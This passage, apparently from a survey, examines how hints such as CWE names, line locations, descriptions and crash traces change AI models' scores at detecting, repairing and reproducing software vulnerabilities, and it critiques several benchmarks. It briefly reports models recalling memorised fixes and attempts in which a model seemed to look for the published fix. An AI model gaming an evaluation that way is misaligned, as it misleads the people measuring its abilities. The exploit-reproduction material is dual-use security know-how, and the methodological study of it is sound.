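Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, made this comparison with CWE-Trace, a benchmark of 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version of the code. The historical part has 314 pairs from 2024 or earlier, and the other 103 come from vulnerabilities published in 2025.

Eight models judged each piece of code twice, first without a hint and then with one such as "Check for CWE-416 Use After Free". In this type of weakness, a program keeps using memory it has already released. The models could decline to answer, but this counted as an error.

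Zibaeirad and Vieira use two indices to interpret the results. The first, the Directional Failure Index, is the share of vulnerable code that a model flags minus the share of repaired code that it clears:

$$\delta=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}-\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of vulnerable samples that the model flags and misses, and *TN* and *FP* are the numbers of repaired samples that it clears and flags. A model that always answers "vulnerable" scores +100 percentage points, and one that always answers "safe" scores −100. The index measures which answer a model favors, not how well it detects vulnerabilities, so a perfect detector and a coin toss would both score zero.

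The second index, the Contextual Gain Ratio, is the change in accuracy when the prompt contains the hint. Despite its name, it is a difference:

$$\rho=\frac{TVD+TPV}{2}-\frac{VD+PV}{2}$$

*VD* is the share of vulnerable code flagged without the hint, and *PV* is the share of repaired code cleared without it. *TVD* and *TPV* are the same shares with the hint. If *h* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, a model that always gives a verdict has accuracy (1 + *h* − *f*)/2, so *ρ* is half the change in its net score. In the invented example above, *ρ* is 10 points for the hint that helps the model tell the versions apart and zero for the hint that only makes it flag more code.

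The table shows results for seven of the eight models on the historical pairs, but *ρ* is averaged over the historical and newer pairs. The eighth, Qwen3-4B, gave a verdict on only 37% of the historical samples.

| Model | Vulnerable code flagged, no hint | With hint | Repaired code cleared, no hint | With hint | *ρ* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 98.7% | 4.5% | 0.7% | −0.6 |
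| CodeLlama | 75.9% | 92.3% | 21.2% | 11.2% | +4.5 |
| StarCoder2 | 16.2% | 32.2% | 64.7% | 50.0% | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 84.4% | 61.1% | 16.6% | 43.0% | +1.3 |
| Mistral | 88.2% | 20.1% | 10.5% | 73.9% | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 72.6% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 91.1% | +0.9 |

With the hint, CodeLlama's detection rate on vulnerable code rose by 16 points, but the share of repaired code it cleared fell by ten points, so most of the gain came from answering "vulnerable" more often. Mistral answered "vulnerable" less often with the hint, missing most of the vulnerabilities it had previously flagged and clearing most of the repaired code.

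An accuracy of about 50% can be hard to interpret. With or without the hint, DeepSeek-R1 flagged nearly every sample as vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini cleared nearly every one. Both were right about half the time because half the samples were vulnerable.

The published Directional Failure Index averages the answers with and without the hint, so it can conceal the hint's effect. On the historical pairs, Mistral's index is +77.7 without the hint and −53.8 with it, but the published value is +11.9, which suggests a fairly balanced model. Zibaeirad and Vieira describe the models' leanings as stable, which is largely true between the older and newer vulnerabilities, but Mistral's leaning reverses when the hint is added.

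Most of the changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, especially with only 103 newer pairs. The best model, CodeLlama, had an overall accuracy of 52.1%. When the models had to name the weakness themselves, only 4.2% of their answers on the newer code were exactly right. The hint gave them information they usually couldn't work out, but they could still barely tell vulnerable code from repaired code, so the missing name was probably not their main difficulty.

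Training on vulnerability data did not solve the problem either. Zibaeirad and Vieira trained 15 models from three base models and five datasets, four of which included practice questions with CWE hints. The hint improved accuracy by more than five points for only one of the 15, a version of Qwen3-4B that gained 9.5 points. Its accuracy with the hint was still below 50%, partly because it sometimes declined to answer. The hint lowered the accuracy of one version of DeepSeek-R1 by 28 points.

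Seven of the eight original models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the eighth, GPT-4.1-mini, is a small commercial model from 2025. Larger models may use hints better. Neef and colleagues' results for Claude are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because their tests didn't include repaired code.

*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* found a similar trade-off on kernel code with ten older models. When the prompt included the CVE and CWE identifiers, nine of the ten flagged fewer vulnerable samples. For example, Mixtral's correct answers fell from 224 to 110 on vulnerable code and rose from 77 to 194 on repaired code. Across both kinds of code, no model's total of correct answers changed by more than 16. The models may have flagged fewer samples because matching a given classification is a stricter condition than containing any vulnerability.

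### Combining the hint with a location and more code

A model may need to see more of the program before it can use a hint. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested this idea with an evaluation called CORRECT. Its prompts contain the function and four kinds of help:

- the true CWE and its description
- related code, such as the other functions that this one calls
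- the comment "//potential" on the statements along the path that leads to the vulnerability
- an instruction to consider only those statements and the relevant inputs

The related code averages 13,249 tokens, compared with 1,574 for the function itself.

One of their examples shows why this code matters. A function assembles a message and stores its length in a variable that can't exceed 65,535. If the message is longer, the count restarts from zero, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The repair uses a larger variable. GPT-4o still flagged the repaired function, because the request for memory might fail and leave the program using an invalid address. The concern was reasonable, but a helper function elsewhere stops the program if the request fails, which even an expert couldn't have known from the repaired function alone.

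Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. GPT-4o compared each model's reasons with the known fault. A warning about a vulnerable function counted only if the reasons included that fault. A warning about a repaired function counted as a false alarm only if it concerned the repaired fault. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, a model that flagged a repaired function for another reason had to ignore that reason and try again, up to four times.

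Without the related code and with ordinary scoring, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. With the full prompt and strict scoring, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. Its precision was close to 0.8, and it got 37% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for a coin toss. This was the full DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the version in the CWE-Trace table.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to context, but their main comparison changes both the prompt and the scoring. Ordinary scoring counts it as an error when a model flags a repaired function for an unrelated reason. Their scoring may not, and that difference alone would raise precision. The coin-toss figure is also a poor baseline, because their scoring considers the reasons given and a coin toss provides none. The judge agreed with a human check in 91 of 99 cases.

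The experiment also didn't remove the CWE while keeping the related code and the marked path, so its result measures how well a model does with all this help, not how much naming the weakness contributes. Even with the help, DeepSeek-R1 missed about half of the vulnerabilities or gave the wrong reason for them.

Li and colleagues examined 37 cases in which either DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, but not both, wrongly reported the old fault in repaired code. In eight, the model missed the repair. In the other 29, it identified the repair but classified it as insufficient. Pointing the model to the right statements and weakness cannot prevent the second error, because the model has already found the repair.

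More detailed prompts can also coincide with fewer false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (2025) uses models to check warnings from static-analysis tools, which search code for faults without running it. Its prompt, which includes guidance on the type of weakness and a trace of how data moves through the program, reduced false alarms more than a baseline did. The type of weakness comes from the tool's warning, so the hint would be available in normal use. But the prompt combined the guidance with the trace, and the trace may account for most of the improvement by letting the model check whether dangerous input reaches the vulnerable operation.

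### The best prompt for a model or a weakness

Instructions on how to analyse code can shift a model's verdicts as much as a hint can. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, tested ten models on 593 vulnerabilities in large C and C++ projects and on the repaired code. "Zero-shot" means that the prompts contained no worked examples. There were four prompts:

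- Baseline asks for a yes or no and the relevant CWE numbers.
- Chain-of-Thought sets out a six-step analysis.
- Think asks the model to record its reasoning in a separate section before its assessment.
- Think & Verify adds a confidence score and a second check of the findings.

The baseline is described as asking about a specific CWE, but its published template asks only whether the code contains "any vulnerabilities". None of the published templates names the weakness, so the experiment compares instructions for how to do the task rather than hints about which weakness to look for.

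With the baseline prompt, DeepSeek-V2 detected 94% of the vulnerabilities, by far its highest rate with any prompt, but recognised only 3% of the repaired samples as safe. With Think & Verify, it detected 56% of the vulnerabilities and correctly recognised 65% of the repaired samples. The next table therefore gives the average accuracy on vulnerable and repaired code for four of the models.

| Model | Chain-of-Thought | Think | Think & Verify |
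|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama 7B | 52.7% | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.8% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 48.7% | 49.0% |

Zibaeirad and Vieira report that the effect of a prompt differs from one model to another. The clearest case is Gemma 2, which did best with Think and lost seven points with the extra verification. The choice among these three prompts made little difference to Llama 3.1's results. Think & Verify had the highest average accuracy for the other eight models, so the effect of a prompt varies less between models than the results on vulnerable code suggest.

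The baseline scores are less reliable. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B detected only 0.3% of the vulnerabilities with the baseline, which suggests that it almost always answered "no". It should then have been right about nearly all the repaired code, but its published score on that code is 49.9%. If the score on repaired code is doubled, the two scores add up to between 98% and 102% for all eight models that aren't specialised in reasoning, as expected of models that can't tell vulnerable code from repaired code. This pattern suggests a counting error. If so, much of the reported improvement over the baseline on repaired code is not real.

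The best combination of model and prompt also varied with the type of weakness. With Think & Verify, DeepSeek-R1 7B had an accuracy of 69.2% on race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B reached 70.3% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for its data. But ten models, four prompts and ten types of weakness give 400 scores, and even the most common type had only 58 vulnerabilities, so some scores would have been high by luck.

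Changes in wording can produce differences of a similar size. Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025), in *Beyond prompting*, tested 40 prompts on 77 vulnerable Java methods and their fixed versions, using GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved F1 by up to ten points. Prompts that asked directly for a verdict scored between 0.53 and 0.69 and tended to make the models answer "vulnerable". Because half the methods were vulnerable, always giving that answer would have scored 0.67, only 0.02 below the best of these prompts.

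## Giving the location and a description when a model repairs code

In a repair task, the model is usually told that the code is vulnerable, so a hint can't raise its score merely by making it more likely to report a vulnerability. A location shows where the code needs fixing, and a description explains what the patch has to prevent.

In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of information on the 230 PATCHEVAL vulnerabilities that have runnable tests, which come from Go, JavaScript and Python projects. They tested ten models (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3-Max and two versions of ByteDance's Doubao 1.6) and three agents (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code). The agents all ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main comparisons.

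The standard prompt contained the vulnerable function, background knowledge about the vulnerability and instructions to reason step by step. With one attempt at each of the 230 vulnerabilities, the models repaired 34 to 52 and the agents repaired 43 to 53.

### Marking the line

Wei and colleagues then told the three best models which line of the function to work on. The table shows how many repairs succeeded.

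| Line given in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| Exact line | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| A line within five | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| A line further off | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

Giving the exact line added seven to ten repairs per model. Giving a random line within five lines of the right one made little difference on average, though DeepSeek-R1 gained five repairs. When the line was further off, GPT-4.1 made seven fewer repairs, Gemini three fewer and DeepSeek-R1 one fewer.

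Each number comes from a single run, so some of these differences could be chance. Wei and colleagues also tested removing the step-by-step instructions, which contain no facts about the vulnerability. This changed the ten models' totals by between −4 and +5, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. All three gains from the exact line are larger than these changes, but only one of the losses from a distant line is. The evidence that a correct line helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a wrong one does harm.

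The exact line comes from the official patch, so it shows where the developers put their fix, which may not be where the fault is. If the web shop's developers had fixed the search function by checking the surname in its first line, the prompt would point to that line, although the fault is in the line that builds the query. The hint also reveals part of the solution's design, and a developer who doesn't yet have a fix could not supply it.

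The official patch changes code in more than one place for 110 of the 230 vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues describe the exact-line prompt as giving all the lines that the patch changes, and the two inaccurate prompts as giving one random line. The prompts may therefore differ in completeness as well as accuracy.

All four prompts also included the background knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much giving the line would help without a description. Camporese and Massacci's four templates would measure this because they fill or empty the two fields separately. Finding the location was not the only difficulty, since Gemini failed to repair 73% of the vulnerabilities even when given the exact lines.

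### Removing or adding other information

The next table shows how repairs changed when Wei and colleagues altered other parts of the standard prompt.

| Change | Tested on | Change in repairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Vulnerable function withheld | 3 agents | −6 to −21 |
| Background knowledge withheld | 10 models | −12 to −23 |
| Step-by-step instructions removed | 10 models | −4 to +5 |
| Test feedback added | 10 models | +24 to +73 |

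When the agents were not given the vulnerable function, SWE-agent repaired 32 vulnerabilities instead of 53, OpenHands 43 instead of 49, and Claude Code 29 instead of 43. Searching the whole project also raised Claude Code's average token use per vulnerability from 0.3 million to 2.5 million. The agents had to stop after 100 interactions or 30 minutes, so some may have reached a limit before writing a patch.

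Access to the whole project can also lead an agent to change the wrong code. For example, the tool go-getter passes web addresses to the version-control program Git, and an attacker could write an address that Git would read as a command option. The developers fixed this vulnerability by adding two dashes before the address, which tell Git that no more options follow. Gemini alone wrote the same fix, but OpenHands with Gemini rewrote several other Git commands and failed.

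Withholding the background knowledge reduced the models' average from 41 repairs to 25. The three models in the line experiment made an average of 19 fewer repairs without it, more than twice the number they gained from being given the exact line. Among the agents, SWE-agent made 23 fewer repairs, Claude Code six fewer and OpenHands only one fewer, although all three ran the same model.

The knowledge combines the CWE and CVE details with an example of an earlier, similar vulnerability, so these results can't show which part mattered. The CVE description might help by explaining how the attack works, or by mentioning a feature that leads the model to the right code. The example might help by showing a suitable kind of fix. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) argues that a model needs information about which repair strategy restores the violated security requirement, such as a limit on memory access.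 The weakness type alone may not provide that information.

Test feedback had by far the largest effect. After a failed patch, the model received the compiler's error message or the result of the failed attack and could try again, for up to five rounds. Gemini's total rose from 52 to 122 with five rounds and to 134 with ten.

The feedback came from the same tests that determined the score. A developer with a working attack could also use it as feedback, but would need other tests to check whether the patch stops variations of the attack. Extra attempts alone would have produced some additional repairs. Wei and colleagues did not test repeated attempts without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the information in the feedback.

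### Locations and memorised fixes

Camporese and Massacci suspect that an exact location may help a model recall a published fix instead of working one out. They note that repair benchmarks use public vulnerabilities, whose fixes are probably in the models' training data. Many earlier prompts also removed the faulty lines and asked the model to fill the gap. When the gap is in exactly the right place, the model can complete text it has seen before, which language models do well. Its score would then be weak evidence that it can repair a new vulnerability.

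To test this, they plan to move the marker two, four or eight lines up or down within the function. They reason that a model working from the marked line should rarely find the right fix when the marker is wrong. A model relying on memory should do about equally well however far the marker is moved. It might ignore the marker and repeat the fix it remembers, or any wrong marker might stop it from recognising the code.

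The paper is a registered plan, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. The planned models are GPT-3.5, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with versions that predate the benchmark. Each model will get one attempt per prompt, and a second model will review the patches before testing.

Camporese and Massacci illustrate the idea with GPT-3.5 and their nine-line Java function, which has an unchecked conversion in line 6. When they marked line 2, which contains only a curly bracket, GPT-3.5 still wrote the same fix as the developers. When they marked line 8, which returns the finished array, it identified that line as the faulty one and wrote a wrong patch.

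Camporese and Massacci ask how the first result could be likely without memorisation, but the function is short, and anyone who understands it can see that a bracket is harmless and that the conversion is unsafe. The second result is hard to explain by memorisation alone, because a model repeating a known fix would not need the marker. They expect that markers below the fault may confuse even a model that has memorised the fix. This makes their hypothesis harder to refute, since both following and ignoring a wrong marker can count as signs of memorisation.

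The plan includes a better test of memorisation, using rewritten programs that have no published fix. If a model repaired the originals much more often than the rewritten versions, memorisation would be a likely explanation. Equal results would be less informative because some of the rewriting only changes names, and Camporese and Massacci expect that a model could adapt a remembered fix to the new names.

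The size of the datasets is another difficulty. The Java collections that they plan to use have only 50 to 100 suitable vulnerabilities. Suppose two prompts each lead to 20 repairs in 50 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in success rates is

$$0\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.4\times0.6}{50}}\approx\pm0.16.$$

Even identical scores would then be compatible with a true difference of up to 16 percentage points in either direction, so an equivalence test could not show that the prompts perform within, say, ten points of each other. Combining results from several models would help, but only to a limited extent, because all the models would be attempting the same repairs.

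Wei and colleagues' line experiment is the closest existing evidence. All three models did better with the exact line than with a distant one, so the marker clearly influenced them. But with the distant line they still made 84% to 98% as many repairs as with no line. They may have reproduced a memorised fix, or they may have inferred from the function that the marker was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the official fixes may be in the training data.

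Models can also recall fixes when the prompt doesn't mark a line. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents whole C and C++ projects, an input that triggers the vulnerability and the commands for building the program. According to a summary of the paper, about a quarter of the agents' fixes were memorised patches. To limit this, Shen and colleagues moved vulnerabilities into different code and altered the code around them.

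### Finding the fault in a whole file

Other researchers have examined failed repairs to see whether the model had found the fault. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o4-mini, three versions of Gemini up to 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and four versions of Qwen3. Each prompt contained the full source code of the vulnerable file. A repair counted as successful if an attack that worked on the original program failed on the patched one.

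The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five of the 23 vulnerabilities, and all 12 models repaired about 7% on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then sorted the attempts of six reasoning models by outcome.

| Model | Repaired | Vulnerability missed | Found, but patch failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2 | 13 | 8 |
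| o4-mini | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | 0 | 18 | 5 |

The models missed the vulnerability in 92 of 138 attempts, or 67%, which made localisation the main cause of failure. They found it in the other 46 attempts but repaired it in only 14 of them. If a location hint had led them to the vulnerability every time and their success rate had stayed the same, they would have repaired it in about 30% of all attempts. The figure could well be lower, because the vulnerabilities they missed may also be harder to repair.

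The prompt may have caused some of the misses, since it asked the models to look for any programming errors, logical flaws or vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a patch every time, so in 14 cases it must have changed something other than the intended vulnerability. Some of these changes may have fixed real flaws, but the score depended on one particular attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried three additions to the prompt:

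- The type of vulnerability slightly helped Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking did no better, and DeepSeek-V3 did worse.
- An example of another vulnerability with its correct patch did not noticeably improve the success rate or the format of the patches.
- Step-by-step instructions slightly helped Qwen3-8B Thinking but made little difference overall.

The experiment used only 23 vulnerabilities, so one extra repair raises a model's score by more than four percentage points. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3 repaired three, and the two models that did better when told the type repaired none. The experiment could therefore have detected only a large effect.

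These results seem to conflict with PATCHEVAL, where background knowledge made a large difference. One possible explanation is that PATCHEVAL's background knowledge included the CVE description, while the VulnRepairEval prompts did not. A description of the attack may be more useful than the name of a weakness, especially in a large file. The PATCHEVAL models also had much less code to search, because they received the vulnerable function.

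When the models were run as agents with SWE-agent, three of the eight improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, according to the results published by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, although they write that most improved. DeepSeek-V3 had declined to write a patch for 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities. As an agent, it declined only six times, and its repairs rose from three to six. DeepSeek-R1's repairs fell from four to one.

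They also did not test whether the program still worked, so a patch could count as a success even if it disabled the vulnerable feature. DeepSeek-V3 often filtered the input instead of correcting the faulty code, which can stop the known attack but leave the program open to others.

A model can miss the fault even in a single function. In *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined incorrect repairs by a version of GPT-4o they had trained for this task. Localisation errors accounted for 49% of these failures in Go and 43% in C and C++. However, the main measure of success was an exact match with the developers' patch, so some repairs counted as incorrect may have been valid.

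### Stronger models and revised tests

Newer models do much better on PATCHEVAL, though part of the improvement comes from changes to the tests. In July 2026, its maintainers released PatchEval-Verified, which uses the same 230 vulnerabilities. According to the project page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the original tests were tied too closely to particular patches. The new tests check whether the vulnerability is gone, regardless of how the model removed it.

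Agents receive the CVE description and the project, but no function or line. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, repaired 193 of the 230 vulnerabilities, and the lowest listed result was Qwen3.7 Plus's 144. In 2025, the best agent that wasn't given the function had repaired 43. The models, agents and tests all changed between the two results, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. Memorisation could also contribute, since the vulnerabilities date from 2015 to 2025.

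The revision also affects how to interpret the line experiment. If a test accepted only patches similar to the official one, showing the model where the official patch goes could help it pass without making its repair more secure. An example of an earlier fix could have the same effect. Repeating the 2025 experiments with the new tests would show how much of the benefit remains. A current model that usually finds the right function by itself probably also benefits less from being told the location.

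Other 2026 results confirm that models have improved at repairing code. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compared ten combinations of model and agent software. It found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which covers finding and patching security bugs, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80.4% on 5 November. Neither comparison shows how the models would have performed with more or less information.

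Scores also depend on the tests, which can be too strict or too lenient. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) found that five security tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting those tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points. In *PatchBench*, counting a patch as successful when it stopped one known attack inflated solve rates by an average factor of 1.83.

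Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, checked patches against both the known attack and the tests that developers had written for their own fixes. On 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust, Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the attack in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%.

One example from Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) is a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which creates a list of numbers. The function crashes when it receives the number 9.9 and an empty list. A patch that rejects every such mixture of types prevents the crash, but it also rejects 9.9 together with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. A report of the crash alone doesn't include this requirement. They note that developers' tests can also reflect a preferred repair strategy or coding conventions, so a patch that fails one isn't always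 wrong.

Le and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 to test whether giving an agent the attack itself helps. For 62 bugs in Go, the attack was a short program that showed which function to call and with what input. Adding it to the prompt mostly made the agent better at stopping the attack it was given. The number of patches that stopped the attack rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

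For 25 bugs in C and C++, the attack was usually a data file that is hard to interpret, and adding it changed neither result. Those bug reports already included a crash record showing where the program had failed, so the file may have added little. Instructions for building and testing the software helped more. With them, 23 C and C++ patches stopped the attack, up from 18, perhaps because the agent could then check its own work. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where the standard commands are easy to guess.

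1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) provides the best evidence on how wrong descriptions affect recent models. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six newly disclosed vulnerabilities, chosen partly because their fixes were unlikely to be in the training data. All six needed changes in several parts of the code. They wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, some with incorrect information, and collected 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the published fix.

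| Information in the prompt | Complete fixes with no harmful side effects |
|---|---:|
| Correct information and guidance on the fix | 31% |
| All prompts combined | 26% |
| Wrong cause or wrong direction for the fix | 15% |

Correct guidance led to about twice as many clean fixes as wrong guidance. The table doesn't show how much either differs from no guidance, so it can't separate the benefit of correct information from the harm of wrong information. Results also varied greatly between the six vulnerabilities, and thousands of attempts at the same six repairs are weaker evidence than the same number of attempts spread across more vulnerabilities.

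Many patches that passed treated only the symptom. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, an attacker could insert commands into text that the program evaluates as code. Both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text, but the proper fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as complete fixes, with or without side effects, had this kind of weakness.

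## Levels of information for agents working through a whole codebase

An agent that can open any file in a project can find much of the information a prompt might otherwise give it. But searching adds to the task, and PATCHEVAL's agents repaired fewer vulnerabilities when they had to find the vulnerable function themselves. Several security benchmarks therefore control difficulty by providing the same task at several levels of detail, where less detail leaves the agent more to work out. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, lists four additions that make such tasks easier: a description of the vulnerability, its patch, a crash trace, and an input that triggers the fault.

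### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 memory errors from 188 C and C++ projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, found the errors, and the developers later fixed them. To reproduce a vulnerability, the agent must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

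The table shows the four levels and the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, running in the agent software OpenHands.

| Level | Information for the agent | Success rate |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | Level 0 plus a text description of the vulnerability | 9.4% |
| 2 | Level 1 plus a crash trace with functions, files and line numbers | 13.1% |
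| 3 | Level 2 plus the patch and the repaired source code | 17.1% |

The description added 5.9 percentage points, the crash trace 3.7 and the patch 4.0. With 1,507 tasks, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from one model in one agent program.

Even at level 3, the agent failed about five tasks in six. None of the levels includes the input, which can be hard to construct even after the agent understands the fault. The known input is longer than 100 bytes in about two thirds of the tasks, and agents solved only around 10% of those tasks at level 1.

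The score at level 0 understates what an agent can find without help. The agent may look for any vulnerability, but a crash counts only if the repaired version doesn't crash too, so finding a different flaw usually doesn't count. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them descriptions. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 found 22.

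### Several kinds of information in each step

The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but they typically give the fault's approximate location, type and cause. Wang, Shi and colleagues removed vulnerabilities for which they couldn't write an informative description. Moving from level 0 to level 1 therefore fills the location and hint fields together, so the gain of 5.9 points can't be divided between them.

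The crash trace gives a more exact location, although a program can crash some distance from the faulty line. The patch shows where the developers made their fix and what they changed. At level 3, the agent can also compare the complete old and new versions.

The levels are cumulative, so the 3.7-point gain from the crash trace is for an agent that already had the description. The trace might add more for an agent given no other information.

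Switching models or combining the results of several agents raised the score by similar amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks at level 1, slightly more than GPT-4.1 solved with the patch. Four agent programs running GPT-4.1 each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% at level 1, but together they solved 18.4%. Several attempts with only a description may therefore solve as many tasks as one attempt with all the information.

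The test setup also affects the result. In May 2026, GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% at level 1 on Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government library of AI tests. The agent had no internet access but had some security tools preinstalled. Its score differs from the original result by 2.2 points, more than half of what the crash trace added.

A description could also help a model recall a vulnerability from its training data. At level 0, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 vulnerabilities published after its training data ended (3.5%), and at level 1 it reproduced eight (5.6%). Its rate for older vulnerabilities rose more, from about 3.5% to 9.7%. Recall would explain the larger rise, but the numbers are small. Wang, Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer vulnerabilities at level 1 for any of the four models they checked.

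### Which level is realistic

Wang, Shi and colleagues match each level to a situation they consider realistic. At level 0, someone is looking for unknown flaws. At level 1, a researcher has read a public report, such as a CVE record, without a working example. For level 2, the paper cites a survey in which security professionals considered the exact location of the vulnerable code necessary for a complete report. Level 3 represents the period after developers release a patch but before most users install it.

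In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) chose level 1 as the most realistic. They liken it to a developer having the code and a bug report but still having to work out how to reproduce the bug. In their view, levels 2 and 3 give away part of the solution.

The crash trace given at the higher levels comes from running the input that the agent is supposed to produce, which is a good reason to avoid those levels when measuring skill at reproducing bugs. A developer who already has that input doesn't need to reproduce the bug from scratch. Level 1 also depends on the known answer, because GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the notes that developers attached to their fixes. A developer with a new bug report has no such note, and the report may be vague or wrong about the cause.

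García-Carrasco and colleagues tested 12 configurations of Qwen models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each attempted ten CyberGym tasks three times and succeeded in 12 to 21 of the 30 runs (40% to 70%). These rates are much higher than GPT-4.1's 9.4%, but the researchers deliberately included many tasks that leading agents usually solve.

In almost all the runs that the researchers examined, including failed ones, the agent identified the vulnerable function and correctly explained the fault, but it often failed to produce a working input. A more exact location would probably have helped these models little on these tasks, since they had already found the function from the description and the code. The researchers didn't test this by running the other levels.

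### Where current models stand

The CyberGym results by level date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 83.1% at level 1 in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark, such as a description that doesn't match the patch, so small differences between top scores mean little.

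Companies still publish mostly level 1 results, as depthfirst points out. This makes it unclear how much the description contributes to current scores. A model that solves 90% of the tasks at level 1 can gain at most ten percentage points from a crash trace and a patch. Level 0 results would be more informative, because a large gap between levels 0 and 1 would show that the model still depends on someone else having found the vulnerability.

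Results from other benchmarks suggest that current models still struggle without information. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack web applications without source code or hints. Claude Opus 5, the leading model in late November 2026, solved 22 of 100 tasks. The low score may have other causes, because each task has four stages the agent must complete and the tasks differ from CyberGym's in many ways besides the missing description.

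### From a weakness type to a full report

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, divided the information into different steps. They used 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid rewards, in 25 software systems. The agent always had the code and access to the running software, and had to demonstrate the vulnerability with a working attack. It received one of four amounts of information:

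1. Nothing about the vulnerability
2. The CWE number and name
3. The CWE and the title of the original bug report
4. The whole report

The second step isolates the kind of hint that Neef and colleagues gave their agents for searching WordPress plugins. The title can also indicate roughly where the bug is. For example, one title mentions deleting an organisation's projects, which points the agent to a particular feature. A full report also gives the steps for reproducing the bug and technical details, sometimes including the file and line numbers.

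The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each agent completed at the two ends of the scale, with up to three attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues built the custom agents.

| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | 19 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | 13 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 23 |
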